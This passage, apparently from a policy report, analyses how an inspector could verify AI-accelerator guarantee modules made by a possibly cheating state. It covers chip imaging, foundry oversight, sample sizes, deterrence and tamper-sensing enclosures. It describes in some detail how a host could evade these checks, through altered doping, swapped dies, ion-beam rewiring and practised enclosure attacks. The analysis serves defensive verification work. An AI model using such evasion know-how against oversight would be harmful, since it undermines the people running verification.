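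The ban would probably have to cover more than the identical pairs. The 65 nm chip had no identical pairs, but the new method still failed to recognise up to about a fifth of the cells in most of the ten most similar pairs, and about half in two of them. Better pictures would shorten the list of banned pairs. The inspector should also check the library against photographs of a real chip, because in the running case the library would come from the host's own foundry.

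### When the attacker owns the foundry

Dorschel and colleagues assume an attacker who can only replace a cell with another from the same library, because "no practical defenses are feasible" against an essentially unrestricted attacker. This is a reasonable model of a thief who intercepts the layout on its way to the foundry, or of one dishonest employee with access to the files. Swapping cells does not disturb normal production, so the attacker needs no accomplices.

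The host in the running case can do nearly everything that unrestricted attacker can. It controls the masks, the manufacturing steps and the staff. It could draw a new cell outside the library that resembles a permitted one, and no list of banned cells would include it. It could also change only the wiring above the cells, alter the doping of the silicon, or put a different die in the package after the inspector had approved the first.

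But the host also has to avoid discovery, and the inspector can keep the sampled chips indefinitely. A more thorough examination could find traces of most of these changes. Removing all of a chip's layers one by one exposes the wiring, and a wrong die can be found by opening the package. The shapes of an imitation cell's transistors or lowest wires might reveal it, although Dorschel and colleagues warn that photographs of the lowest metal layer would add little for cells that are simple opposites of each other.

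Altered doping is the hardest to see. Electron microscopes can reveal it under special conditions, but Dorschel and colleagues expect that examining a whole die this way would be extremely costly and use up more chips. An inspector might use this method only on the parts where a small change does the most damage, such as the signing circuit and the random number generator, but a host that knew this would try to make its change elsewhere.

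The published experiments therefore show that one low-effort, nearly invisible attack is easy to prevent, but not that an inspector could catch a host with its own foundry. Preventing that attack would push the host towards changes that take more work or are easier to find. It is hard to say how much more work, because no public study has tested a well-equipped inspector against a state-owned foundry.

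Ilhan and colleagues also doubt that any single technique is enough, and would put the most effort into checking the chips where an attack would do the most harm. A guarantee processor would rank near the top of these. In their survey, Cankaya and colleagues include malicious components from outside suppliers, altered doping and substituted dies among the possible attacks, and note that nobody can repair any of them once the chips are in use. Ilhan and colleagues also think that neutral verification authorities could help, as could ways for foundries to share production data without revealing trade secrets.

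### Filling the gaps in the layout

Another approach is to make the layout harder to alter. Design software cannot pack cells perfectly, so an ordinary layout has gaps where an attacker could add circuits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest held to see whether designers could close these gaps.

Four teams with 23 designers spent an estimated 3,240 hours on the layouts of six encryption circuits, using an academic imitation of a 7 nm process. They shrank the chips, moved cells closer together and added working circuits to the empty spaces. On one circuit, the most successful team raised the share of occupied space from 53 to 88 per cent. Three attackers then tried to insert 36 trojans designed to leak secrets, cause errors or waste power. Their software could remove unnecessary parts of the design and rearrange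 the rest to make room.

The defences made most of the attacks harder. Many of the altered layouts broke the foundry's design rules, so the foundry probably could not have made working chips from them without further repairs. But no team blocked every trojan. After the contest, the attackers improved their software and tried again on the top three teams' layouts. The number of trojans that fitted without breaking any design rule rose from 1 to 18 out of 108, and each attempt took only tens of minutes of computing.

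These attackers had to rely mainly on automatic tools, because Knechtel and colleagues assumed a foundry employee who must work quickly to avoid suspicion. A host could have a large team work on the same task for a year. Hardening the layout would therefore not keep a determined host out, but it could still help the inspector. An extra circuit in a tightly packed layout has to displace something, so more of the chip would differ from the published design. This benefit is plausible but untested, because nobody in the contest manufactured the altered layouts or examined them under a microscope.

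### How the work grows with area and resolution

The microscope takes up most of the time. Puschner and colleagues needed about 34 hours to photograph 2.1 square millimetres of the 90 nm chip, and about 36 hours for just under 1 square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. Their software then took only two to five hours per chip. The four chips work out as follows:

| Process | Area (mm²) | Microscope time (hours) | Hours per mm² | Hours per million cells |
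|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2.09 | 34 | 16 | 75 |
| 65 nm | 1.85 | 23 | 12 | 40 |
| 40 nm | 1.05 | 53 | 50 | 58 |
| 28 nm | 0.96 | 36 | 37 | 25 |

Imaging time grows in proportion to area if the microscope settings stay the same. It grows faster with resolution, because halving the width of each pixel quadruples the number of pixels. The figures do not rise smoothly from one process to the next, probably because the microscope settings differed.

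The last column shows that the 28 nm chip was the quickest to photograph for a given circuit. Chips made with an older process take less time per square millimetre, but the same circuit takes up much more space on them. The advantage of an older process is that the results are more reliable.

Suppose the guarantee processor is a 28 nm chip measuring 5 by 5 millimetres. It would contain about 38 million cells if they were as densely packed as on the test chip. One microscope would need about 940 hours, or 39 days, to photograph the layer of cells. At the rate that Dorschel and colleagues achieved, about 2,400 cells would cause false alarms. Spending five minutes on each would take an analyst another 200 hours. This is a lot of work for one chip, but a government could easily do it.

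Imaging a leading accelerator would take much longer. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on a die of 814 square millimetres, and the later Blackwell design joins two dies of about that size. At the 28 nm rate, imaging one layer of an H100 would take about three and a half years. But the H100 is made with a 5 nm-generation process, which places the finest wires roughly a third as far apart. Pixels a third as wide would increase the number of pixels ninefold, and one microscope would need about 31 years. Zeiss sells an electron microscope with 91 parallel beams, which might reduce this to about four months if each beam worked as fast as a single-beam microscope.

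The inspector might not be able to interpret the pictures. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on recovering circuits from chips at 22 nm or below, and none of the methods for older chips was free of errors. They conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. They also tried the software and data that accompanied the papers, and could reproduce key results for only seven of the 187 papers. Their evidence is public research, so intelligence agencies and commercial laboratories may be further ahead.

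The inspector would also lack the accelerator's layout, unless the host disclosed one of its most valuable trade secrets. Comparing one accelerator with another would not help if the host had altered them all. With an interlock, however, the inspector can look for larger additions. The 50 megabytes of hidden memory in the earlier example would match the capacity of the H100's entire second-level cache, which takes up a visible part of the die. Finding a block of that size takes far less resolution than checking individual cells. But flash memory is much denser, and a separate memory die could be small enough to hide elsewhere in the package, so the inspector would have to search the rest of the package too.

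The contrast is a strong argument for a separate guarantee processor on an older process, but it is less clear whether such a chip could do everything designers want. Broadcom's first Tomahawk chip, which directs traffic in data centre networks, handled 3.2 terabits per second on a 28 nm process in 2014. A modern network card handles 800 gigabits per second, a quarter of that, so 28 nm is not obviously too slow. But the Tomahawk did not have to encrypt the traffic, and it had more than seven billion transistors. Every function the two states add to the module lengthens the inspection.

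### Delayering several copies in parallel

A complete check would also have to photograph the wiring, because the host could have changed it. If the 25-square-millimetre chip had ten layers of metal, and each took as long to photograph as the cells, one microscope would need more than a year. The real figure would be lower, because the upper layers usually have thicker wires, which are faster to photograph.

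Laboratories can save time by working on several copies at once. With ten copies and ten microscopes, each team would grind its copy down to a different layer, and all the photographs could be ready in about 39 days. Each team could focus on stopping at one depth, and a team that went too far would lose only its own copy and could start again with another. The running case would have enough modules to make this practical, whereas a nuclear inspector may have only a few copies of a detector.

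This method's weakness is that it combines ten different chips into one picture. This is harmless if the chips are identical, as they should be when the foundry has printed them with the same masks. But if the host used a second set of masks for a fifth of the modules and changed only one layer of wiring, the team assigned to that layer would have only a one in five chance of having an altered chip. Delayering every layer of one chip avoids this problem, but takes longer and leaves no second chance after a mistake. How many chips the inspector should examine depends on how many the host needs to corrupt and how well the inspector can watch production.

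### X-rays, infrared light and electrical tests

Delayering destroys the chip, so a chip the inspector has checked can never go into service. X-rays could in principle show every layer of a chip without destroying it. A contributor to *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on Flashbots' forum, quotes Puschner and colleagues, who thought X-rays looked more promising than delayering in the long run. Steffen Becker, one of those researchers, told the trade fair COMPAMED that synchrotron experiments had already had some initial success.

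Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray methods for chips still need a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator, often hundreds of metres around, that produces very intense X-rays. At the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, researchers distinguished details of about 19 nm on a chip in 2019 and about 4 nm in 2024. That is fine enough for modern circuits, but they achieved it only on tiny areas. The sharpest image from 2019 covered a circle 40 micrometres across, and a 25-square-millimetre chip has about 20,000 times that area. Technicians may also have to thin the chip or cut out a sample first, and intense X-rays can damage transistors. For now, X-rays could help an inspector settle a suspicion about one small part of a chip, but could not replace the electron microscope.

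Infrared imaging is far cheaper. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a suitable camera can look through the back of a chip if the package leaves it exposed. The hardware designer Andrew Huang has used this to develop a way to inspect chips still attached to a circuit board. The resolution is too low to identify individual cells, but the images might reveal a substituted die or a large extra block. An inspector could therefore photograph every module in infrared and use the microscope on only a few.

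Electrical tests can also cover large numbers of chips. They can detect an added circuit because it uses some power and may slow down nearby signals. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), which reviews the main methods of detecting trojans, reports that electrical screening is usually worse than imaging at locating the added circuit and may need larger samples to limit false alarms. Becker also expects that tests of a chip's inputs and outputs will never be as accurate as imaging.

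These tests work best with a trustworthy chip for comparison, but Knechtel and colleagues point out that nobody can assume one exists when the foundry is under suspicion. The inspector could create a reference by measuring some modules electrically before delayering them. If photographs of the delayered modules matched the layout, the measurements would show how a good module behaves, and the inspector could compare them with measurements of the surviving modules. This could expose a module with a substantial extra circuit, but normal variation between chips would probably hide a swap of two cells among 38 million.

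## Overseeing production and deciding how many modules to inspect

Because delayering destroys a chip, the inspector has to judge the modules that go into service by what observers saw during production and by testing a random sample of finished modules. Aarne and Petrie propose measures of both kinds, mainly for the guarantee processor. Some of these measures are much less effective when a single government controls the factory, the roads and the customers.

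### From the factory to the data centre

Aarne and Petrie would begin by locking the manufacturing equipment, where feasible, so that it produces only the agreed design. A representative of an international body would have to authorise any other design. Such a lock can check which masks and settings a machine has loaded, but the host's engineers maintain the machines and could tamper with the lock. They could also alter the masks instead, so the inspector should check those too. A mask typically carries its pattern at four times the size of the finished circuit, and it can be checked without destroying anything. Both states could then keep the masks under seal between uses. This would make a second, altered set harder to use, but the host could still change the settings of the machines that add dopants, which leaves no trace on any mask.

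The next control is to put foreign observers in the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, strict access controls and one person on site from each major bloc at all times. A chip typically spends two or three months in the factory and goes through hundreds of steps, mostly inside closed machines, so observers would see very little of the circuit.

But they would have little silicon to watch. Foundries print chips on wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and one wafer holds about 2,700 chips measuring 5 by 5 millimetres. The 100,000 guarantee processors in the running case would need about 40 wafers, which fit in two standard carrying boxes. A few observers could escort both boxes through the factory and count the wafers at every machine. The host could still alter a wafer inside a machine, but would find it hard to swap in wafers made elsewhere. If the guarantee processor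 shared a chip with an accelerator the size of Nvidia's H100, the same order would take about 1,600 wafers even if every chip worked.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspecting and continuously monitoring chip factories as highly feasible in less than a year, and also proposes interviewing employees and auditing inventory. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests monitoring everything that enters or leaves the site and fitting instruments to the machines to measure how much they produce. These measures are better at detecting unauthorised production than altered circuits. Aarne and Petrie also want background checks to find employees with links to intelligence agencies. These checks protect a factory against infiltration, but in the running case the inspector suspects the government that holds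 the records.

After fabrication, someone other than the maker would test every guarantee processor. In the running example, the tester would have to be foreign and would probably still miss a hidden switch.

Random routing sends the processors from each production line to different test sites, so that nobody can steer a bad batch to corrupt testers. If the host controlled one site in three, a single bad processor would have a one in three chance of going there, and ten bad processors would have about a one in 59,000 chance of all going there. But the host could swap processors between boxes after the draw, unless the inspector's staff packed the boxes.

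Aarne and Petrie would then ship the parts between facilities in highly secure, tamper-evident packaging. The host can practise opening identical packaging, and can delay a shipment for as long as it has a plausible excuse. The inspector could send a courier with each shipment, which is practical when the whole order of chips fits in a van.

The last control is to assign finished devices to customers at random, so that nobody can buy up a corrupted batch. This scatters the bad modules even if the host's government is behind every customer. If 1,000 of the 100,000 modules were corrupted, a cluster of 16,000 accelerators would contain about 160 of them, and the other 15,840 would report accurately. To hide a training run, the host would have to bring the corrupted modules together, and inspectors might notice the move. Random assignment is much less effective against a host that wants to extract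 a model, because a single bad module in any cluster that holds the model may be enough.

Aarne and Petrie describe their controls as largely independent layers. An attacker would have to corrupt several machines, add backdoors to particular batches, rig the routing, control a test site and then escape a final sample. They conclude that production would probably not be the weakest link. Their conclusion is convincing for an outside attacker, who would need a separate operation for each step. But the host could order most of the steps itself, so the inspector depends mainly on the foreign testers, the random draws and the final sample, which the host does not control. The two states would have to generate the random numbers for the draws jointly.

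### How many modules to destroy

Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in 1,000 for the final sample. Testers would feed each device many different inputs, check that it disables itself when tampered with, and image the chip in detail.

Suppose that the host has corrupted *n* modules and the inspector examines a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the total. Each corrupted module has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping the sample. The chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one is:

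1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1/1,000 and *n* is 1,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one corrupted module is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. Aarne and Petrie give the same figure in a footnote, but they mislabel the formula as the chance that the sample includes none.

In the running case, sampling one in 1,000 modules means destroying 100. The table shows the chance that this sample catches at least one corrupted module, and how many modules the inspector would have to destroy for a 20, 90 or 95 per cent chance. It assumes for now that the examination never misses a corrupted module.

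| Corrupted modules | Chance if the inspector destroys 100 | To destroy for 20% | To destroy for 90% | To destroy for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | over 99.9% | 2 | 15 | 19 |
| 2,048 | 87% | 11 | 110 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 22 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 10% | 220 | 2,280 | 2,950 |
| 10 | 1% | 2,210 | 20,600 | 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 20,000 | 90,000 | 95,000 |

An inspector who destroyed a sample of 150 modules would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that had corrupted 2,048 modules, enough to hide a training run the size of DeepSeek's. The inspector would almost certainly catch a host that had corrupted the 16,000 needed to hide a run the size of Meta's.

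A host that wants to run or fine-tune a model in forbidden ways needs to corrupt far fewer modules. If it corrupted 100, the inspector would have to destroy about 3 per cent of the total to have the same chance of catching it. Extracting a model may take only one corrupted module. Even if the host corrupted ten to be safe, the inspector would have to destroy more than a quarter of all the modules, and the host would have to build about 135,000 to have 100,000 left.

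The cost of inspection depends on whether the guarantee processor is a separate chip or part of the accelerator. A separate chip made on an older process is cheap to replace, but examining a built-in processor destroys the accelerator too. At the $30,000 that Baker and colleagues cite for an H100, replacing 300 accelerators would cost $9 million and replacing 25,900 would cost almost $780 million.

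Microscope time is a tighter limit. Imaging the layer of cells alone takes about 940 hours per chip, so 100 microscopes running continuously could finish 300 chips in about four months, but 2,950 chips would take more than three years and 25,900 would take 28 years.

Aarne and Petrie would save money by imaging only some of the sampled devices. The 63 per cent chance would then not apply to changes that only imaging can reveal. If the inspector took 100 modules but imaged only ten, the chance of imaging at least one of 1,000 corrupted modules would be about 10 per cent.

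### When the examination misses the change

An examination can also fail to recognise a corrupted module. Let *d* be its sensitivity, the chance that it detects the change in a module that has one. The inspector now catches each corrupted module with probability *pd*, and the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*

If the sensitivity is one half, the 63 per cent in the earlier example falls to 39 per cent. The inspector can make up for this by doubling the sample. A 95 per cent chance of catching 1,000 corrupted modules would then take about 600 examinations instead of 300, and the same chance of catching ten would take almost 52,000. If the method cannot detect the change at all, as may happen with a copied signing key because copying it need not alter the circuit, *d* and the chance of discovery are both zero however many modules the inspector destroys.

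The formula also assumes that each examination of a corrupted module has an independent chance of finding the change. This is reasonable if examinations miss changes because of dust or blurred pictures. But a host would probably test a change on copies under its own microscopes, then make that same change in every corrupted module.

If there is a 50 per cent chance that the host has found a change the inspector's method can never detect, destructively examining 300 modules when 1,000 are corrupted gives a 48 per cent chance of discovery. Examining 3,000 raises that only to 50 per cent. If the method instead missed half the bad modules at random, examining 3,000 would make discovery almost certain. An inspector who fears an undetectable change should therefore spend money on a second method of examination before enlarging the sample.

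Deliberate tests can help estimate the sensitivity. Aarne and Petrie want authorised teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt production, with rewards for success. If such a team planted 20 altered chips and the inspector found them all, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that the sensitivity for changes of that kind was at least 86 per cent. The inspector would learn little from the test about kinds of change the team had not thought of. Aarne and Petrie would also give security researchers randomly selected devices to attack, and publish the oversight procedures. They argue that secrecy would achieve little, because the states most likely to attack the system would know the procedures anyway.

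### Whole batches and single modules

The number of modules the host corrupts depends on how it makes the change. If it alters the only set of masks, every chip has the change, and examining one chip is enough, provided the method can detect the change. If it uses altered masks for only one wafer, it corrupts about 2,700 modules, and a random sample of 100 would have a 93 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Taking one chip from each of the 40 wafers would guarantee that the sample includes an altered chip.

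A host can also alter only part of a wafer. The printing machine exposes one rectangle at a time, no larger than 26 by 33 millimetres, which fits about 30 of these chips. By changing masks for a single rectangle, the host could corrupt as few as about 30 modules. To be sure of sampling a corrupted one, the inspector would have to take a chip from every rectangle, which means more than 3,000 chips.

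Sampling by wafer or rectangle works only if the inspector knows where each chip came from. Otherwise, the host could relabel chips from an altered wafer to make them seem to come from several good ones. Observers in the factory could prevent this by recording every chip's position before the wafers are cut. This would make the sample much more informative, even though the observers cannot see the circuits.

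A host can also alter finished chips one at a time. Engineers already repair prototypes by using a focused beam of ions to cut and reconnect individual wires. If each chip took five hours, one machine would need about seven months to alter 1,000 chips, and ten machines would need about 11 months to alter 16,000. A state could afford to alter thousands of chips this way, but it would have to keep a large operation secret and take the chips out of the inspector's sight.

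These differences mostly favour an inspector who is worried about large training runs. Corrupting thousands of modules is easiest with altered masks, which leave the same change on whole groups of chips. Extracting a model, however, requires one or two individually altered modules, which would probably escape both the sample and the observers. The host could also alter them after the inspector takes the sample, so inspections have to continue once the modules are in service.

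### The nuclear standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, also relies on random samples. Its 2001 *Safeguards Glossary* sets the probability of detection at 90 per cent for "high" and 20 per cent for "low". According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, detection means that inspectors find at least one defective item when there are enough defective items to yield a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, roughly the amount that might be enough for a bomb.

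Two states that relied on modules would need a similar threshold. If they set it at 1,000 corrupted modules, the inspector could reach the IAEA's high level by destroying 230 modules and its low level by destroying 22. If they set it at ten, the inspector would have to destroy 20,600 modules to reach the high level.

Nuclear inspectors sometimes have to examine an equally large share of the items. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans, each containing a kilogram of plutonium. A state could obtain a significant quantity by emptying only eight of them, so inspectors would need to check about 250 cans for a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. They can check so many because weighing a can or measuring its radiation leaves the contents intact. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year.

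Baker also estimated the work involved in checking AI chips for tampering. If there were 2.5 billion chips in the world and a violation required 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting it. Baker considers this manageable relative to the size of the world economy, but the estimate of the disruption assumes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day and destroys none. Inspectors could therefore meet the nuclear standard if many modules were corrupted, but if only a few were, they would need a cheap, non-destructive examination that can detect a subtle change in a circuit.

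### How much risk deters a covert cheat

The inspector may not need a 90 per cent chance of detecting cheating. By Cankaya's rule, cheating is not worthwhile once the expected loss from discovery exceeds the expected gain. If the inspector samples 100 modules, cheating is worthwhile for a host that corrupted 1,000 only if it values the possible gain at more than 63 per cent of the loss. That threshold falls to about 10 per cent for 100 corrupted modules, 1 per cent for ten and 0.1 per cent for one. A modest sample can therefore deter preparations for a large hidden training run, but probably not the theft of a single valuable model.

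In Aarne and Petrie's model of deterrence, the discovery of cheating starts an unrestricted AI race. They value continued cooperation at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. If the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state gains from cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. They expect this chance to stay close to 50 per cent if the other side discovers the cheating quickly.

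The model can also give a rough target for the sample. Suppose the host would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if the corrupted modules went undiscovered, and a 50 per cent chance if the inspector found them at the factory. Cheating would then be worth 1.215 if undiscovered and 0.675 if discovered, so the host would do better to cooperate if the chance of discovery was above about 40 per cent. A 63 per cent chance would be enough, but if the examination missed half the changes, the chance would fall to 39 per cent, which would not. If the host valued winning at 2 instead of 1.5, the inspector would need an 86 per cent chance. Nobody knows how a government would value these outcomes, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their results are quite sensitive to the value of winning. The IAEA's 2022 glossary also calls the deterrent effect of its inspections "essentially non-quantifiable".

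The nuclear record offers some evidence that inspections deter cheating. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq and Yugoslavia had planned to. But some states built secret facilities instead, and the IAEA repeatedly failed to detect them. Inspecting a good sample of the modules produced could likewise lead a host to cheat by another method, which would still be progress if that method were harder to carry out or easier to detect.

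The host also has to trust everyone who helps alter the modules. Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector might be able to identify most of the leading hardware security researchers and give them a chance to report a violation. One academic they interviewed estimated that the United States had only 100 to 200 such researchers, including graduate students. Interviewing them privately would raise the host's risk of discovery without destroying any modules, though the researchers might stay loyal to the host.

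### Sabotage or a manufacturing fault

Deterrence is weaker if the host can explain away what the inspector finds. Dust can break a wire or join two together, but it does not build a working logic gate where the layout has none. An extra gate with useful connections would therefore be strong evidence of sabotage. A missing connection would be much easier to blame on an accident, even if it made the random number generator predictable. Finding the same fault on several chips would not prove it was deliberate, because an accidental flaw in a mask also repeats on every chip it prints. A host that wanted an excuse would choose a change that looked like an ordinary fault, although this would limit what the change could do.

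Larger samples also produce more false accusations. If one honest chip in 100 had a difference that nobody could explain, a sample of 300 would include at least one such chip 95 per cent of the time. The IAEA usually keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less when it checks nuclear accounts. To meet that standard with 300 chips, the inspector could fail to explain a difference in no more than about one honest chip in 5,800. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn what its typical false alarms look like, and to agree on an investigation that determines whether a difference came from error or malice.

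Baker and colleagues list steps for such an investigation. The inspector could ask for an explanation, then take larger samples from the suspicious area, and then request access it would not normally have. In an extreme case, it could demand that the host switch off some of its data centres until the investigation is over. If a module looked suspicious, the natural next step would be to examine more chips from the same wafer. Each side should keep some of these chips, or the host could claim that the inspector had altered the evidence in its own laboratory.

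The two states could also agree to reject any batch with an unexplained difference. The IAEA has a comparable category, the anomaly, which includes conditions that prevent it from ruling out a violation, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. Rejecting the batch would protect the inspector without accusing the host, but it is a mild penalty because the whole order takes only 40 wafers. If the host faced a 63 per cent chance of discovery and lost only the batch, it could keep trying and would succeed after about three attempts on average.

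Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter a state from exploiting a series of ambiguous violations. Repetition also makes an innocent explanation less believable. If 5 per cent of honestly produced batches were rejected, three in a row would be rejected by chance only once in 8,000 times, unless the batches shared an undiscovered fault.

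## Enclosing the module and checking it for tampering in service

After passing inspection at the factory, a module spends years in the host's building, next to the accelerator it monitors. The host can make identical copies and practise on them until an attack works almost every time, a danger that Cankaya raises for any verification system. O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that tools for such attacks are also getting cheaper, including electron microscopes, which can reveal a chip's weak points, and focused ion beams, which can rewire it. The secure enclosure has to keep the host away from the chips inside, or at least ensure that a break-in leaves a trace.

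### How an enclosure senses a break-in

The usual way to detect tampering is a conductive mesh, a fine wire that runs back and forth across the inside of the casing. A circuit constantly measures the wire's resistance or capacitance. A drill that cuts the wire changes the reading. Petrie and Aarne would add sensors for temperature, radiation, lasers and sudden voltage changes. Cold matters because some memory chips, when frozen, keep their contents longer after the power is cut, which gives an attacker time to read a key. These sensors can react within about a millisecond, but they need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the module first.

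Radio waves are another way to monitor a casing. A transmitter inside a metal casing sends out a signal, which reflects off everything inside, and a receiver records the pattern of reflections. Anything that enters the casing changes the pattern.

An envelope can also generate the key that protects its contents. The lines of a mesh vary slightly between copies, so each envelope has its own electrical measurements. At start-up, a circuit inside takes these measurements, calculates a key from them and uses it to decrypt the module's firmware and secrets. If somebody has drilled through the mesh, the key comes out wrong and the data stay unreadable. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function, or PUF. It needs no battery while the module is switched off, but calculating the key can take seconds, so a running module still needs active sensors. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an attacker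 might read the key from the wires inside while the module is using it.

If the host makes the envelopes, it might measure each mesh before sealing it and calculate the key. To prevent this, the inspector would have to watch the sealing, or the module would have to combine the envelope's key with a secret number from the inspector.

### What the enclosures have withstood

The best-known certified example is the IBM 4758, a card that banks used to protect cryptographic keys. IBM wrapped the circuit board in a mesh, sealed it in resin and put it in a metal case. According to Tech Monitor, IBM said the card would erase its secrets if it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage or extreme heat or cold. IBM dates the card's certification to November 1998, when it became the first product to reach Level 4, the highest level of the American standard FIPS 140-1. A Level 4 module must detect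 cutting, drilling, grinding and dissolving, and must not leak keys when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. A version of the card with weaker tamper detection reached only Level 3.

In 2001, two Cambridge researchers extracted keys from an IBM 4758 secure coprocessor through a flaw in its banking software, without opening the case. An enclosure does not protect a module's secrets if a flaw in the firmware lets an attacker extract them.

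Vincent Immler, a co-author of O'Gara's paper, led development of a research envelope that generates its own key. Immler and colleagues described it in 2018, and the following year they reported on 115 covers of a related design made from flexible circuit board. They tested the covers with physical attacks, including drilling, and under changing environmental conditions. They aimed for protection comparable to Level 3, so even complete success would not have matched IBM's card.

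Another group, led by Paul Staat, tested radio monitoring on computer servers. A machine pushed metal needles into the case, and under ideal conditions the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests used only metal probes. A plastic or glass tool would disturb radio waves less.

Work on enclosures for AI accelerators is at an earlier stage. Cankaya and colleagues cite Jonathan Happel's 2026 work as an example of a tamper-proof enclosure, but the reference is to the website of the company TamperSec, not to a report of tests. In a recruitment notice, jonathan h writes that TamperSec's product prevents modifications to AI chips at the scale of nanometres. This is the company's own description, and an inspector would want to see the results of attacks on the product.

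Petrie and Aarne found no public report of anyone breaking the current Level 4 devices. They still think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they find it difficult to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters in the running case because an attack that takes a month of expert work on each module could extract a model but could hardly hide a training run on 16,000 accelerators.

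### Heat, cables and repairs

IBM's cards use a few tens of watts at most, while one Nvidia B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200, and all this heat has to cross the enclosure. Designers could put a mesh between the chip and its cooling plate, on a sheet of ordinary flexible circuit-board plastic a tenth of a millimetre thick. The B200's two dies cover about 1,600 square millimetres, so pushing 1,200 watts through the plastic would take a temperature difference of roughly 375°C, and the chip would fail long before that. A silicon sheet of the same thickness would add less than one degree, but a mesh on silicon would be a new product.

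The alternative is to put the cooling plate inside the enclosure too. Air cooling then needs holes in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal foam, which blocks any straight path through and has a shape the radio system can monitor. Liquid cooling needs either pipes through the wall or a closed loop inside that passes its heat to a second loop outside.

Power and data cables also have to cross the wall. An attacker can disturb the voltage through the power cable, which is a thick conductor, and the module has to encrypt any data that leaves the enclosure. Enclosing a whole rack of 72 accelerators would keep their fastest links inside, where they would need no encryption. But the enclosure would have to let out about 86 kilowatts of heat, and an attacker who defeated it would reach all 72 accelerators at once.

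Repairs also favour small enclosures. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta, as quoted by Petrie and Aarne, attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to hardware. Most interruptions leave the chips usable, but some chips fail permanently. If 5 per cent of accelerators did so each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about 16 in five years. The operator could install spares from the start. This is easier in Nvidia's racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where one dead chip disrupts the routing of data. Allowing repairs inside the enclosure instead would give the host a legitimate reason to open it.

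### False triggers across 100,000 modules

A sensor can mistake an ordinary event for an attack. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms become an operational problem in a cluster of thousands of chips. Suppose each of the 100,000 accelerators in the running case has its own enclosure with ten sensors, any of which can permanently disable the accelerator. If each sensor averages one false alarm every 1,000 years, each enclosure has about a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any year. That would disable about 1,000 accelerators a year, or nearly three a day.

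| Chance of a false trigger per enclosure per year | Accelerators disabled per year | Replacement cost at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | $30 million |
| 0.1% | 100 | $3 million |
| 0.01% | 10 | $300,000 |

A host could probably afford even the highest of these rates, since the whole fleet would cost about $3 billion. But the sensors would need to be extremely reliable to achieve that rate. An enclosure that checks its sensors 1,000 times a second makes about 32 billion checks a year, so a 1 per cent annual rate allows only about one false alarm in three trillion checks.

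False triggers also help a host that wants to cheat, because they hide its failed attacks. Suppose the host practises an attack until it works 99 times in 100, then uses it on 1,000 modules in a year. About ten of these attempts will set off the enclosure. If 1,000 enclosures a year go off by accident, ten more will not stand out, because the yearly total would vary by about 30 by chance. If only ten a year go off by accident, a total of 20 would be suspicious, since chance would produce 20 or more in about one year in 290.

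The inspector therefore has to examine disabled modules instead of accepting the host's explanation. Aarne and Petrie want failed devices sent to a trusted facility for destruction. In the running case, that facility should first look for drill marks and altered wiring, because a failed attack is more likely to turn up among disabled modules than in a random sample.

### When evidence is enough

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a module that only verifies, as long as nobody could tamper with many devices undetected. A module that enforces rules needs an enclosure that disables the accelerator when someone tampers with it, because evidence of tampering won't deter a host that is willing to cheat openly.

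To protect secrets, the hardware should instead erase them. In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe, tampering wipes the secret information on both the accelerator and the guarantee processor, including the signing key. Permanently disabling the accelerator is optional. Petrie and Aarne also propose that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal, so that someone can investigate when the signal stops.

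Erasing the key would be useful even in an agreement that needs only verification. If the casing were purely tamper-evident, the host could open one module, copy its key and sign false reports on an ordinary computer until the next inspection, perhaps months later. If the module erased its key in time, the host could not sign false reports with it. After a false trigger, inspectors would then have to visit to restore the module, but no accelerator would be lost. At the 1 per cent rate, they would have to make about four such visits each working day.

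Neither erasure nor evidence of tampering helps once a model has leaked. If the host copies out the weights in January, an inspector who finds a hole in the casing in December cannot recover them.

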